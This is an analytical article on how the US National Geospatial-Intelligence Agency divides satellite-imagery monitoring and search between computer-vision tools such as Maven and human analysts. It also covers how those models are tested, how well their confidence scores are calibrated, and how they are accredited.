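# How satellite-imagery intelligence divides work between machines and analysts: monitoring known sites and searching for unknown activity

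## What imagery analysts do, and the four kinds of work they divide

Geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) is intelligence drawn from imagery, maps and other data tied to a place. The lead US agency for it is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the White House, the armed forces and other parts of government. For most of the field's history, people examined all the imagery themselves. Computer vision software, which finds and labels objects or changes in images, now does some of this work, and agencies have to decide how much more to give it.

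The National System for Geospatial Intelligence's *Geospatial Intelligence (GEOINT) Basic Doctrine* (2018) uses an example to distinguish imagery from imagery intelligence. A photograph of some buildings is imagery, while the finding that the buildings belong to a factory for a particular weapon is imagery intelligence. Getting from the photograph to the finding takes several steps, and much of the argument about machines is over which of those steps machines can do.

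### From a request to a report

The work starts with a question, such as whether bombers have returned to an airbase. Under *JP 2-03* (2017), the US military's joint doctrine for GEOINT, staff first search the archives, since a usable picture may already exist. If none does, they write a collection requirement. A manager ranks it against other requirements and tasks a satellite or an aircraft. Collection can still fail, because a satellite passes over a given spot only at certain times and cloud or darkness can spoil an optical image. If collection succeeds, technicians and software turn the raw data into something an analyst can read.

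Analysts call reading imagery "exploitation", and the time allowed depends on the kind of work. A first look, for anything of immediate significance, must be finished within 24 hours. A fuller report that draws on several kinds of source takes one to seven days. An in-depth study of an installation has no deadline. In each case, the analyst notices an object, identifies it, compares the scene with earlier images, decides what it means and reports.

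The discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962 is a good example, although a U-2 spy plane took the pictures, not a satellite. Tasking was the slow part. Caddell recounts in *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (2017) that on September 10 two of President Kennedy's senior advisers ordered U-2 flights to stay out of Cuban airspace because they feared newly discovered anti-aircraft missiles. For five weeks no flight covered the interior of the island. A reconnaissance satellite photographed western Cuba on October 1, but the weather was poor and the resolution was too low to show the missile sites. Reports from human sources of missiles in the west got the restriction lifted, and on October 14 a U-2 came back with 928 photographs.

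Eight cans of film reached the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), a predecessor of NGA, just before ten the next morning, according to NGA's *13 Days Over Cuba* (2022). The interpreters' first job was detection. Dino Brugioni, one of NPIC's founding officers, said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Document Deep Dive* that an interpreter looks for "anything that is alien to that environment". NPIC's staff knew Cuba's sugarcane fields, ranches and baseball diamonds, so tents and missile trailers stood out.

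To identify the objects, the interpreters also used photographs that attachés had taken at Moscow parades and technical manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Brugioni recalled that a measurement specialist then put the objects at 65 feet long. By nine that evening the team was convinced that they were SS-4s, medium-range ballistic missiles. For comparison, an earlier U-2 photograph from August 29, now in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery*, shows no construction at San Cristóbal, so whatever stood there in mid-October was less than seven weeks old.

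Working out what the missiles meant was a separate task. Missiles of this type could strike the continental United States with nuclear warheads, and the pressing question became how soon they would be ready to fire. Answering it took signals intelligence as well as photographs. NPIC's director, Arthur Lundahl, began telephoning that night, and Kennedy had the news in the morning.

Analysts read the film in about eleven hours, but it had taken five weeks to get a camera over the right place. Faster reading, by people or machines, would not have shortened those five weeks.

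### Two questions, four squares

In December 2018 Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, sorted this work by whether analysts already know the location and whether they already know the activity, as Lopez reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*. The answers form a grid of four squares. The Russian example below is Kalweit's own, and the others are illustrations.

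| | Known activity | Unknown activity |
|---|---|---|
| Known location | Counting aircraft at a listed airfield | Working out why sand is piling up on a charted reef |
| Unknown location | Finding a country's anti-aircraft missile sites by their layout | Judging where, when and how Russia might go into central Europe |

The airfield count is an example of monitoring, which means repeatedly checking listed sites for expected kinds of activity. The analyst knows the site's baseline, which is its normal level and pattern of activity, and looks for departures from it. In an interview with Esri, a mapping-software company, Kalweit used aircraft at an airfield as an example of an observation an algorithm might make (*A Conversation with Sue Kalweit*, 2019).

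The Soviet SA-2 anti-aircraft sites in Cuba posed the opposite difficulty. They were laid out like a Star of David, which interpreters could recognise anywhere, but the interpreters had no list of places to look. Examining a large region for sites at unknown locations is called broad area search.

In the reef example, the location is known but the activity is unfamiliar. Commercial satellites recorded the building of artificial islands in the Spratlys, in the South China Sea, over 25 months from February 2014. The analyst has plenty of earlier images of a known location to compare, but no ready label for a new kind of work there.

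Analysts working on the Russian question have neither a place nor a pattern to start from. Kalweit classed it as anticipatory intelligence, which means judging what may happen next, including events without close precedent. All the work outside the airfield square involves some discovery, because the activity is unfamiliar, nobody was watching the place, or both.

People still cite the grid because of Kalweit's estimate of how NGA's analysts spent their time. As much as half might go to known activity at known locations. Less than 10 percent went to the square where both location and activity were unknown, although Kalweit most wanted people working on that square.

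If the airfield square takes at most half of analysts' time and the Russian square less than a tenth, the two mixed squares must together take more than 40 percent. Kalweit gave no separate figure for either. Discussions that contrast dull monitoring with deep discovery tend to skip this mixed work, though it may take nearly as much time as the monitoring. SIGNAL Magazine's *The NGA's Emerging Tradecraft* says Kalweit oversees about 2,200 analysts. If the shares applied evenly to all of them, the equivalent of up to 1,100 analysts would work on known activity at known places, and fewer than 220 on the Russian square.

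These numbers are a senior official's estimate, given on a conference panel, not the result of a published time study. Kalweit gave SIGNAL Magazine a similar figure, "almost 50 percent" for the known-knowns, but it adds little independent support because it comes from the same person. Neither account gives a method, or a rule for classing a task that starts in one square and ends in another. Kalweit was also arguing for automation at the time, and expressed regret that monitoring kept talented people from using their full abilities. Still, Kalweit ran the directorate and was well placed to know roughly how the work divided, so the estimate supports "about half" and "a small fraction", but not more precise figures.

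Tasks can move between squares, because a successful discovery adds a site to the list for monitoring. This happened in Cuba. When interpreters found the missiles, the work looked more like a search for a known object at an uncertain place than an unknown-unknown search. A formal US estimate of September 19 had judged that Moscow probably would not put nuclear weapons on the island, but the interpreters already had pictures and measurements of the SS-4, and human sources had pointed to the San Cristóbal area. Within weeks the sites were known too, and aircraft were photographing them repeatedly.

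### Why volume forced the question

NPIC was short of analysts even before the Cuban missile crisis. In O'Connor's *Undercover Algorithm* (2022), a history based on declassified CIA papers, Lundahl recalls that the staff had grown from about 60 to about 225 by 1958, and guesses that they worked 200,000 hours of overtime in a single building. In August 1960, the first successful flight of CORONA, the early American photographic satellite, covered more Soviet territory than all previous U-2 flights combined, though in much less detail. Less than two months later, Lundahl asked for research into machines that could tell man-made features from natural ones and locate specific shapes on film.

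The crisis made the problem plainer. In fewer than 25 days the Navy and Air Force flew 168 low-level missions over targets in Cuba that the interpreters already knew about. In June 1963 John Cain, NPIC's head of research and development, complained in a planning paper that highly trained people were spending their effort on first scans of pictures that were either "negatively significant", meaning that nothing had changed, or highly redundant, showing the same target again and again. He was describing work very close to Kalweit's first square, 55 years before Kalweit. The interpreters could not skip such pictures, because a report that nothing has changed can matter a great deal, and somebody has to look before making it.

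Cain had put his hopes in the Perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. It took in images through a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors and could learn to tell simple patterns apart. But systems like it needed every image at a standard scale and orientation before they could recognise anything, and film of the Soviet Union varied in both. O'Connor adds that computers were far too slow and that Rosenblatt had only a handful of images to train on. NPIC awarded a new contract for automatic target recognition in January 1966 that did not include the Perceptron.

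Work on automation continued but did not bring analysts much relief. *SCORPIUS* (Onishi, 1991) reported the successful end of a five-year research program that used technology from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to demonstrate automated exploitation of aerial images. But a successful demonstration doesn't show that software will work reliably in practice. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) describes the target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle, because changes in weather, lighting or terrain could make it fail. Pierson, who has held the same NGA post as Kalweit, writes that these failures hardened a belief among analysts that only people could read a complicated scene. In 1996, six years after SCORPIUS ended, congressional staff were still predicting in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *IC21* that exploitation would be "the chokepoint",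 with more images arriving and fewer analysts to read them.

Sensors kept improving in the meantime. *Activity-Based Intelligence* (2015), published in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, reported that a Predator drone's video camera covered a patch of ground about 0.1 kilometres on a side. The planned wide-area sensors it described would cover 30 by 30 kilometres, which is 90,000 times the area.

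The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, when drones were producing video faster than people could watch it. Maven used deep learning, in which software learns from many examples, to detect vehicles, equipment and other objects in the footage. Pierson credits its success to its narrow aim of automating a single function within work that analysts were already doing. NGA took over Maven's geospatial side in January 2023. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the volume of GEOINT data could triple within five to ten years.

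Each new image requires detection and comparison, whether or not anything has happened in it, while the work of interpretation grows mainly when something has. Kalweit described a team of three analysts who had well over 100 locations to watch and could look at only a sample of them. With a machine checking every location, one person could take charge of the same list. So even though analysts spent half their time on monitoring, they did not always cover every site, and a machine might check sites that would otherwise be missed as well as save analysts time. Even so, Pierson finds that US agencies in 2026 still rely mainly on people to scan imagery and assess change.

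### Recall, precision and base rate

When a machine looks at images first, it produces flags. Each flag marks an image as containing an object or change worth an analyst's attention. Judging the flags requires three quantities, and an example with invented numbers shows how they differ.

Suppose 100 images come in from a set of airfields, and 10 of them each show one bomber. The base rate, the share of images that show what is being sought, is 10 percent. The machine flags 12 images. Eight of those show a bomber and four show something else, perhaps a cargo plane.

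Recall is the share of the real bombers that the machine flagged, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of its flags that were correct, here 8 of 12, or about 67 percent. Analysts waste time checking the four wrong flags that reduce precision, and they don't learn about the two missed bombers that reduce recall.

A single accuracy score can hide all this. Software that never flagged anything would be correct on 90 of the 100 images and would find no bombers. Precision also depends on the base rate. If bombers appeared in far fewer than one image in ten, as rare targets do in a search of a whole region, false flags could easily outnumber correct ones even though the software worked exactly as before.

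Recall is also harder than precision to measure in daily use. An analyst can quickly work out precision by opening the 12 flagged images. The two missed bombers are among the other 88, so measuring recall means either searching those too or running the machine on images whose contents are already known.

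## Deciding which work goes to the machine

In the airfield example, the machine flagged 12 of 100 images and missed two that showed bombers. Better software might have caught those two, but whether anyone finds them also depends on the agency's rules for who looks at unflagged images and who approves a report before it goes out. There are roughly four ways to set those rules.

### Four arrangements

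In an analyst-first arrangement, a person examines the image first and can then request a machine check. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes American target reviews of this kind. In the last day or two before a planned strike, people review the targets and send any that seem odd for further review by computer vision, which can compare images pixel by pixel. The weakness of this arrangement is that the machine checks only the cases a person has already doubted.

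Flag-and-confirm reverses the order. The machine goes over the images first, and an analyst accepts or rejects its flags before anyone relies on them. The analyst can still scan the other images by hand. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, who helps run NGA's operations, described a similar process in June 2026. According to MeriTalk, he said an analyst first runs computer vision on a new image, which helps show which images to look at, and then works out what the image means.

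A machine-first arrangement can use the same software but has a different rule for images without flags. The machine screens every image, and an analyst needs a reason to scan the unflagged ones by hand. Baker doesn't say what happens to the images the computer didn't pick, so the remark fits either rule.

Finally, an agency can let software produce a report and send it out with no human involvement. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported in June 2025 that NGA was already circulating such products.

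Here is how the 100 airfield images would fare under each rule, on the generous assumption that analysts never make mistakes.

| Arrangement | Images an analyst opens | Wrong flags that reach the reader | Bombers nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst-first | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag-and-confirm | 12, plus any others the analyst chooses | 0 | 2 or fewer |
| Machine-first | 12, plus any others the analyst can justify | 0 | Usually 2 |
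| Machine-issued | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Analyst-first looks best here only because there are so few images. With 100,000, the analysts would never open most of them, and any bomber in those images would go unreported too. Real analysts also get tired and overlook things.

### What should decide the choice

An agency should divide work between machines and analysts task by task. The choice depends mainly on how many labelled examples exist, how much harm a miss would do, how easily a person can check the output, and how much time there is.

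Labelled examples come first because computer vision learns from images in which people have marked the objects, and without them there may be no usable model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2024), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said a typical question for such a model is whether an object is a T-72 tank. The objects can be tiny. In the Council's *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth compared the task with that of an airport camera recognising the face of a cooperating traveller, which fills about 80 percent of the picture. NGA looks for things that occupy about one part in five million of the view, a figure he had deliberately made imprecise, and their owners are often hiding them.

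A model needs more labelled examples when the user wants finer distinctions. Pierson points out that an analyst often needs to know only whether an object is a tank or a truck, while someone choosing targets may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. Labels that specific are scarce and expensive, and they go out of date when an adversary modifies its equipment. NGA planned a labelling effort worth more than $700 million, probably spread over several years. Pierson adds that foundation models, which learn from very broad data before anyone adapts them to a task, have reduced the need for custom labels. That should let machines do a wider range of work, but it helps less with a weapon nobody has photographed yet.

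The consequences of a miss vary just as much. If a machine overlooks a parked transport plane on Monday, the plane may well still be there in Tuesday's image. A mobile missile launcher that has left its garrison may not be found again. Whitworth said that a person may need to double-check the model in situations like targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. In both of his Council on Foreign Relations talks, he used the same three terms to sum up NGA's entire mission. Taken literally, then, the principle would mean that machine-issued products cover little of the agency's most important work.

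Analysts can easily check a machine's output when the evidence is in the image. An analyst can open a flagged image and see whether it shows an aircraft, and might confirm a hundred aircraft in a morning. A claim about what the aircraft are for may take days to test against other sources, and the image alone may never be enough to settle it.

Time can push in the opposite direction from the other three. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that Army leaders want units to make a thousand decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. He also described a 20-person team at Fort Bragg that used Maven tools to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people split a thousand decisions an hour evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to confirm that a vehicle is a tank,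 but it leaves very little time to ask whether the records about a building are out of date.

So the hardest cases are those in which a miss would have serious consequences and nobody has time to look properly. Whether the analyst or the machine looks first makes little difference in these cases. The checking has to happen before the crisis starts, through tests of the model on similar imagery and careful work on the target list. Counting aircraft at well-lit, frequently photographed airfields is at the other extreme, because examples are plentiful, counts are quick to check and another image will arrive soon. It is probably the best candidate for a machine-first rule.

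### Where NGA stands

NGA now works with several of these arrangements at once, and its public statements don't always show which applies where.

NGA Maven, the agency's program for detecting objects, has grown quickly. Whitworth put it at 20,000 active users in May 2025, more than four times the March 2024 figure. By March 2026 it had over 30,000, according to *National Security Space Programs*, testimony to Congress by NGA's deputy director (Markham, 2026). NGA's workforce is about 15,000, so at least half of the users must work elsewhere, mostly in the armed forces. The growth in users is therefore weak evidence of how NGA's analysts spend their day.

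The Maven Smart System is a separate product from NGA Maven. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) explains that NGA Maven analyses imagery, while the Smart System, built by Palantir, brings many kinds of intelligence and military data into one interface. The two increasingly share users, though, as NGA awarded Palantir a $28 million contract to give NGA analysts wider access to the Smart System.

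Whitworth said that the delay in running NGA Maven's models had improved by 80 percent in a year, which is a measure of computing speed. Markham separately testified that military commands had reported cutting the time taken to detect objects of interest by as much as 80 percent in some cases. Neither figure measures how many hours NGA's analysts have gained.

NGA Maven also produces far too many detections for people to confirm one by one. Whitworth spoke of "millions" a day. If that meant two million, and all of the roughly 2,200 analysts Kalweit once oversaw did nothing else for eight hours, they would have about half a minute for each. Whitworth said NGA uses AI to help sift the detections, so flag-and-confirm must often mean that one piece of software finds objects, another ranks or filters them, and a person sees what remains. A correct detection can therefore go unseen, and a test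 of the detector alone would not reveal this kind of miss.

The other large program is ASPEN, the Analytic Services Production Environment for the National System for Geospatial Intelligence. Defense Daily reported that this five-year modernisation began in May 2023 and covers NGA's work from exploiting images to distributing reports. In a March 2024 lecture, Whitworth assigned Maven to targeting and ASPEN to warning, which he considered the larger problem because it covers the whole world. ASPEN is meant to establish each site's baseline from analysts' structured observations, which are standardised records of what they saw. When something departs from the baseline, a "human-machine team" raises the alarm, which is closer to flag-and-confirm than to the machine raising it alone.

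NGA describes ASPEN's purpose as monitoring known behaviours at known locations and searching for unknown behaviours at unknown ones. This description covers two opposite corners of Kalweit's grid but leaves out the large mixed squares, and it doesn't assign either corner to people or machines. NGA says only that people and machines should each do what they do best, which leaves the division of work largely undecided. In 2026, ExecutiveGov's *NGA Seeks Industry Input for Mercury Contract Supporting GEOINT Systems* reported plans for a new contract to maintain and modernise ASPEN.

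Products made without human involvement depart most clearly from older practice. Whitworth said in June 2025 that NGA had adopted a template that frames each one with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". The president, the defense secretary and military commanders could then see that a machine had generated what they were reading and ask further questions. The label also shows whether software handled the exploitation of the image, its distribution, or both.

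Letting software decide what an image shows, with no analyst checking, is a much larger step than letting it send out a finished report. Whitworth described the labelled products as "100 percent machine-generated", but he did not say how many there were or what they covered, and NGA did not release the template or its full text to Breaking Defense. The statements show that NGA issues such products, but not that it trusts software alone with difficult judgments.

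Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who took over from Whitworth in November 2025, has taken a similar position. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), Bredenkamp promised a plan for an "AI first" agency in which machines handle volume, speed and pattern recognition and people ask what the patterns mean. People would remain in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". Presumably machines would make some of the other decisions alone, so a good deal depends on who determines which ones matter most.

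### Whether machines should look first by default

In August 2026 Pierson argued that machine-first detection should be the standard and manual scanning an exception that somebody has to justify. Pierson's reasoning is that no workforce can keep up with the volume of imagery unaided, and that machines do the first pass faster and more consistently, so an hour of human scanning is mostly an hour taken from interpretation. Pierson argues that agencies still scan by hand mainly because of how they are organised.

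In this account, several causes combine. Analysts answer personally for their judgments, and their careers reward fine individual work, so they have good reason to check things themselves. They have no doctrine for using a machine's confidence score. Procurement rules freeze a model once it is approved, even though the equipment it must recognise changes. Many pilot projects start and then end because nobody has planned how to move them into regular use. Pierson would give every project an operational sponsor, adoption criteria and a termination date, and would put one official in charge across the defense and intelligence agencies.

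Pierson ran NGA's analysis directorate, and much of this is persuasive as a description of bureaucracy. The claim that the technology is already good enough is less well supported. Pierson says that models sometimes outperform people but gives no recall or precision figures. NGA similarly says that Maven's models have improved to meet or exceed human performance, but it hasn't published the comparison. Pierson also calls data constraints and classification "the most persistent challenge", which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the main barriers aren't technical. Some of that problem is institutional, since classification rules keep developers from seeing images that exist. But reform can't produce a large set of training photographs of a launcher that has appeared only twice.

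Pierson's favourite comparison is with radiology, where software makes a first pass over scans and doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. Hospitals have adopted such software unevenly, which Pierson attributes to their struggle to adapt liability rules and professional norms. The comparison is useful for workflow but less reassuring about errors. Intelligence targets may be deliberately camouflaged, and an agency may never learn what it missed, whereas a hospital often learns later whether a patient was ill.

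Pierson and Kalweit give different impressions of how much analysts resist handing work to machines. Pierson describes analysts as anxious about what their value would be if machines examined the imagery first. In December 2018, as Lopez reported, Kalweit said that analysts were positive about help with "monitoring the mundane", including change detection and object identification. Friction would come if a machine gave a definitive interpretation of an activity. Analysts wanted it to offer alternatives and hypotheses that they could test with colleagues.

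The two accounts are compatible if analysts like the idea of automated detection but still check its results by hand. Both come from managers describing their staff, not from surveys. There is little disagreement on the main question of how to divide the work between machines and analysts. Pierson's slogan is "Machines see first. Humans decide." The objection Kalweit reported is to machines making the decisions, which Pierson doesn't propose.

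Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, raises a different problem. He told Albergotti that people may come to rely too heavily on the machine's output, "short-circuiting critical human review". Even if review stays in place, a reviewer with too many flags and too little time can approve them all, and automation bias makes that easier. Pierson wants doctrine on validation and auditing, which would help, but insists on fielding the systems first and says that recommendations that begin with governance "begin in the wrong place". If Shanahan is right, that order is risky, because reviewers may get used to approving flags quickly before the doctrine is in place.

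Albergotti's reporting gives reasons for caution about machines, but it also points to an advantage that critics of automation should consider. In the target reviews it describes, old and new images were compared only if a person noticed something first. A machine-first rule would have run the comparison on every target.

A machine-first default makes sense for familiar objects at familiar places, but requiring analysts to justify manual scanning is a problem. Usually the best reason to scan by hand is a suspicion that the machine is missing things, and the evidence for that comes from scanning by hand. Analysts who must produce the evidence first will scan less, and the misses will stay hidden. An agency could avoid this by approving manual review of a regular sample of unflagged images in advance. That change would make Pierson's proposal fairly easy to reconcile with Shanahan's warning.

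### Where the saved hours go

Kalweit wanted to automate so that analysts would have more time to search for unknown activity. The best-known figure in support comes from Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, which reported in March 2024 that analysts had sorted through 40 percent more sensor imagery in the past year with the help of computer vision.

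If the analysts worked the same number of hours in both years, each image took about 71 percent as long as before (1 divided by 1.4). They used all the time saved on extra images. Had the volume stayed constant, they could have used 29 percent of their hours for other work instead.

More coverage is still worth having. The three analysts Kalweit described could only sample their hundred-odd sites and would surely have welcomed it. Some of the additional images may have come from searches for new sites, but the 40 percent figure doesn't show that discovery grew.

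Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of NGA analysts' hours since Kalweit's estimate in 2018. The closest figure is from Markham's testimony in March 2026, in which Markham credited automated tools with "about 30 percent of basic analytic work". If "basic" meant monitoring familiar sites, and the 30 percent referred to hours, the tools would have freed about 15 percent of all analysts' time, which could have more than doubled the time spent on discovery. But Markham did not define "basic" or say what the 30 percent measured, and the passage is about delivering intelligence to military users, so it may not describe NGA's analysts.

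An example with invented numbers shows what a proper breakdown would need to include. A group of 100 analysts works a total of 4,000 hours a week, with 2,000 hours spent on familiar sites, 400 on discovery and 1,600 on everything else. Automation saves 1,400 of the hours on familiar sites, but reviewing the machine's flags and correcting its labels takes 700, so the net saving is 700 hours. If the analysts spend all of that time on discovery, discovery rises from 400 hours to 1,100.

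| Hours a week | Familiar sites, by hand | Reviewing flags and labels | Discovery | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2,000 | 0 | 400 | 1,600 |
| After automation | 600 | 700 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| After image volume doubles the review cost | 600 | 1,400 | 400 | 1,600 |

In the last row, the analysts have no more time for discovery than they had before automation. Familiar sites again take 2,000 hours, most of which is now spent on review. Automation is still useful, since the analysts cover twice as many images as before. If review took three times as long, they would have to give up discovery altogether and would still be 300 hours short.

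Growth on that scale is quite possible. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, told Congress that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the US government's spy satellites, has added more than 200 satellites in recent years (NRO, 2026). But review work needn't grow as fast as the number of images. If the software can group ten pictures of the same parked aircraft, an analyst may need to confirm them only once.

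Suppose the 700 hours of review cover 8,400 flags at five minutes each. If the number of flags doubles, managers who want to keep the review at 700 hours have two obvious options. They can allow two and a half minutes per flag, which invites the hurried approval Shanahan warned about, or they can set the software to raise fewer flags, which will usually lower recall. Improving the model avoids that choice but requires someone to supply the corrected labels.

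At NGA, analysts often do the labelling. Defense Daily reported that Whitworth described asking analysts to label data to train the machine while keeping up their warning and targeting work. Whitworth conceded in Via Satellite's *NGA Embraces AI to Help Manage Increase in Data* (2025) that structured observations "don't come cheaply". Labelling has so far been a separate job from recording observations, and NGA is trying to convert the observations into labels. If that works, analysts would train the models through their ordinary reporting, and part of the 700 hours would no longer be needed.

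Other demands compete for the hours that are left. Defense One's *Want to join NGA?* (2026) reported that every NGA employee must now take training in AI and data management, and that the agency is rebuilding after staff cuts in 2025. The number who left isn't public. In the example, losing ten analysts would remove 400 hours a week, more than half of the net saving. Managers who want discovery to grow would have to set aside hours for it at the start, because any hours left over from other tasks may not go to it.

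It also matters which analysts spend those hours. Whitworth wanted the most experienced analysts, some with more than 40 years of service, to act as "coaches and mentors" to the models. They are probably also best able to recognise something nobody has seen before, and correcting aircraft labels takes time they could spend on Kalweit's question about Russia.

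## Testing a model before and during use

Analysts label images both to train a model and to check its output in tests. How useful the test results are depends largely on which images the tester picks.

### Choosing the test images

Satellites photograph the same places repeatedly, so a test can easily be too similar to the training data, and therefore too easy. Suppose a developer has 5,000 images of 50 airfields and sets aside a random tenth for testing. Nearly every test image will show an airfield that is also in the training set, often with the same aircraft on the same stands a few days earlier. The model can score well because it has learned those particular airfields, and the developer won't know how it would do at a new one. Developers usually avoid this by splitting the images by place, for example by training on 40 airfields and testing on the other ten.

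How strict the split should be depends on the job. If a model will only monitor those 50 airfields, later images of the same 50 make a fair test. A model for broad area search will have to work in places it wasn't trained on, so its test should include such places. An agency that buys a model for monitoring should test it again before using it to search a whole region.

Keeping test images separate from training images is harder when somebody else built the model. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* quotes Markham as saying in May 2026 that the agency has "neither the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch. A company that trained a model on vast collections of imagery may not know whether they included a given test site. Testers can avoid this problem by using images taken after the training ended, or images the company could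 never have obtained.

A test also needs negative examples, which are images without the object. Some should preferably show things that resemble it. For a mobile missile launcher, negative examples might show empty launch pads and long fuel trucks. If every test image contained a launcher, a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Pierson writes that negative examples often matter as much as positive ones in intelligence work, and that a model used for targeting needs validation across sensors, conditions and time.

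The results should also show how well the model detects objects of different sizes. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the things NGA looks for fill about two hundredths of one percent of the view, or one part in 5,000. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he mentioned one part in five million. In an image of 100 million pixels, an object would cover 20,000 pixels on the first figure and 20 on the second. He probably didn't intend either figure as a specification, but a model that easily detects objects of 20,000 pixels may be very poor at finding objects of 20 pixels.

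### What one overall figure can hide

In a hypothetical test, a developer runs a model that finds launchers on 1,000 images, 900 taken in clear summer weather and 100 over snow. One image in ten shows a launcher.

| Conditions | Images | Launchers | Launchers found | False flags | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear summer | 900 | 90 | 86 | 9 | 99% | 96% |
| Snow | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 91% | 20% |
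| All images | 1,000 | 100 | 88 | 10 | 98% | 88% |

The developer could truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy for a model that misses four out of five launchers in snow. Its accuracy in snow is 91 percent, only one point higher than a model that never flagged anything would score. Overall recall is a better measure than accuracy, but it also hides the problem because only a tenth of the launchers were in snow. In a region where half the launchers were in snow, the same model would find about 58 percent of all launchers.

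Testers need to break a model's results down by weather, season, terrain, sensor and type of object. Radar works through cloud and darkness, but its images look very different from optical images of the same scene, so a good score on one is little evidence of how well the model will do on the other.

Each group needs enough examples to give a reliable result. If a model finds two of ten launchers, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 3 to 56 percent. Even if it finds all 30 of 30, its true miss rate could be nearly one in ten. With five sensors, four seasons, three kinds of terrain and ten types of object, there are 600 combinations, and 50 examples of each would take 30,000 labelled objects. Nobody is likely to have that many for rare equipment. Testers can still cover the combinations that the model will meet most often and mark the others as untested.

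### Whether the confidence scores mean anything

Detection models usually attach a confidence score to each flag. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80 percent of the flags scored at 80 percent are correct. A tester checks this by sorting the flags into bands by score and counting the correct ones in each band.

An experimental US Air Force targeting model did very badly on this measure in 2021. According to Air Force Times, it was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, but its confidence score was 90 percent. Daniel Simpson, then a major general responsible for Air Force intelligence and surveillance, called the model "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data.

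Such errors do the most damage when the agency uses the scores in a fixed rule. If software sends out any detection scored above 90 percent without review, or puts the highest scores at the top of an analyst's list, bad calibration determines which detections people see.

Calibration alone isn't enough, though. In the earlier airfield example, one image in ten showed a bomber. A model that gave every image a 10 percent chance of showing one would be perfectly calibrated on those images, but useless for telling which ones showed a bomber.

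A well-calibrated model can also become poorly calibrated when it is used for a new task. Suppose that at those airfields, flags scored at 80 percent are correct 80 percent of the time. The agency then runs the model over a region where only one image in 1,000 shows a bomber, and everything else about the images stays the same. A score of 80 percent means odds of four to one. At the airfields, the odds before looking at the image were one to nine, so the evidence in the image raised them 36-fold. In the new region the starting odds are one to 999, and the same evidence raises them to 36 to 999. That is a probability of about 3.5 percent, but the model will still give a score of 80 percent unless someone adjusts its scores.

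### The 60 and 84 percent figures

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven are from 2024. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data in a Bloomberg report that year showed Maven correctly identifying objects roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

On those numbers, Maven got 40 of every 100 objects wrong, and people got 16 wrong. But it isn't clear what the test measured. The newspaper's account doesn't list the objects, the sensors or the time each side had to look, or specify whether "correctly identify" covers objects that the machine never flagged. "Maven" could also mean NGA Maven or the Maven Smart System.

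The account has no figure for analysts' accuracy in bad conditions either, though it presumably drops in fog too. It also doesn't give the share of images taken in bad conditions. If Maven was right 30 percent of the time in those conditions and they accounted for a fifth of the images, it must have been right about 68 percent of the time in the rest to reach 60 percent overall. If they accounted for half, it must have been right 90 percent of the time in the rest, which is better than the analysts' overall average. The published figures therefore fit either a model that is mediocre even in good conditions or one that is very good except in bad weather, and an agency would use the two quite differently.

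The comparison also doesn't measure how well a person and a machine would do together. If their mistakes were unrelated, then for about 94 percent of the objects at least one of them would be right (1 minus 0.40 times 0.16). The real gain would be smaller, because cloud and camouflage make both more likely to err, and someone would still have to decide which was right when they disagreed.

NGA's publications since then don't settle the matter. The agency's statement that its models now meet or exceed human performance covers detection, classification and tracking, which are three different tasks. A model could be better than people at finding vehicles and worse at identifying them. In May 2025 Whitworth told the GEOINT Symposium, the field's main US conference, that the best way to measure the year was how quickly the models ran. Speed matters in targeting, but a model can get faster without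 getting more accurate. The figures Markham gave Congress in March 2026 were also about use and speed.

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so that year's figure of 60 percent cannot be taken as Maven's accuracy today. Maven may still be weaker in bad weather, however.

### NGA's accreditation process

In August 2024 Whitworth announced an NGA pilot for vetting models, called the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). The agency hoped the pilot would eventually lead to shared standards across the Defense Department (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). The pilot was to address generative AI as well as traditional computer vision. Whitworth's main concern was positive identification, which means establishing that an object is what the user thinks it is. He said a mistake there might require an apology on behalf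 of the nation or an alliance.

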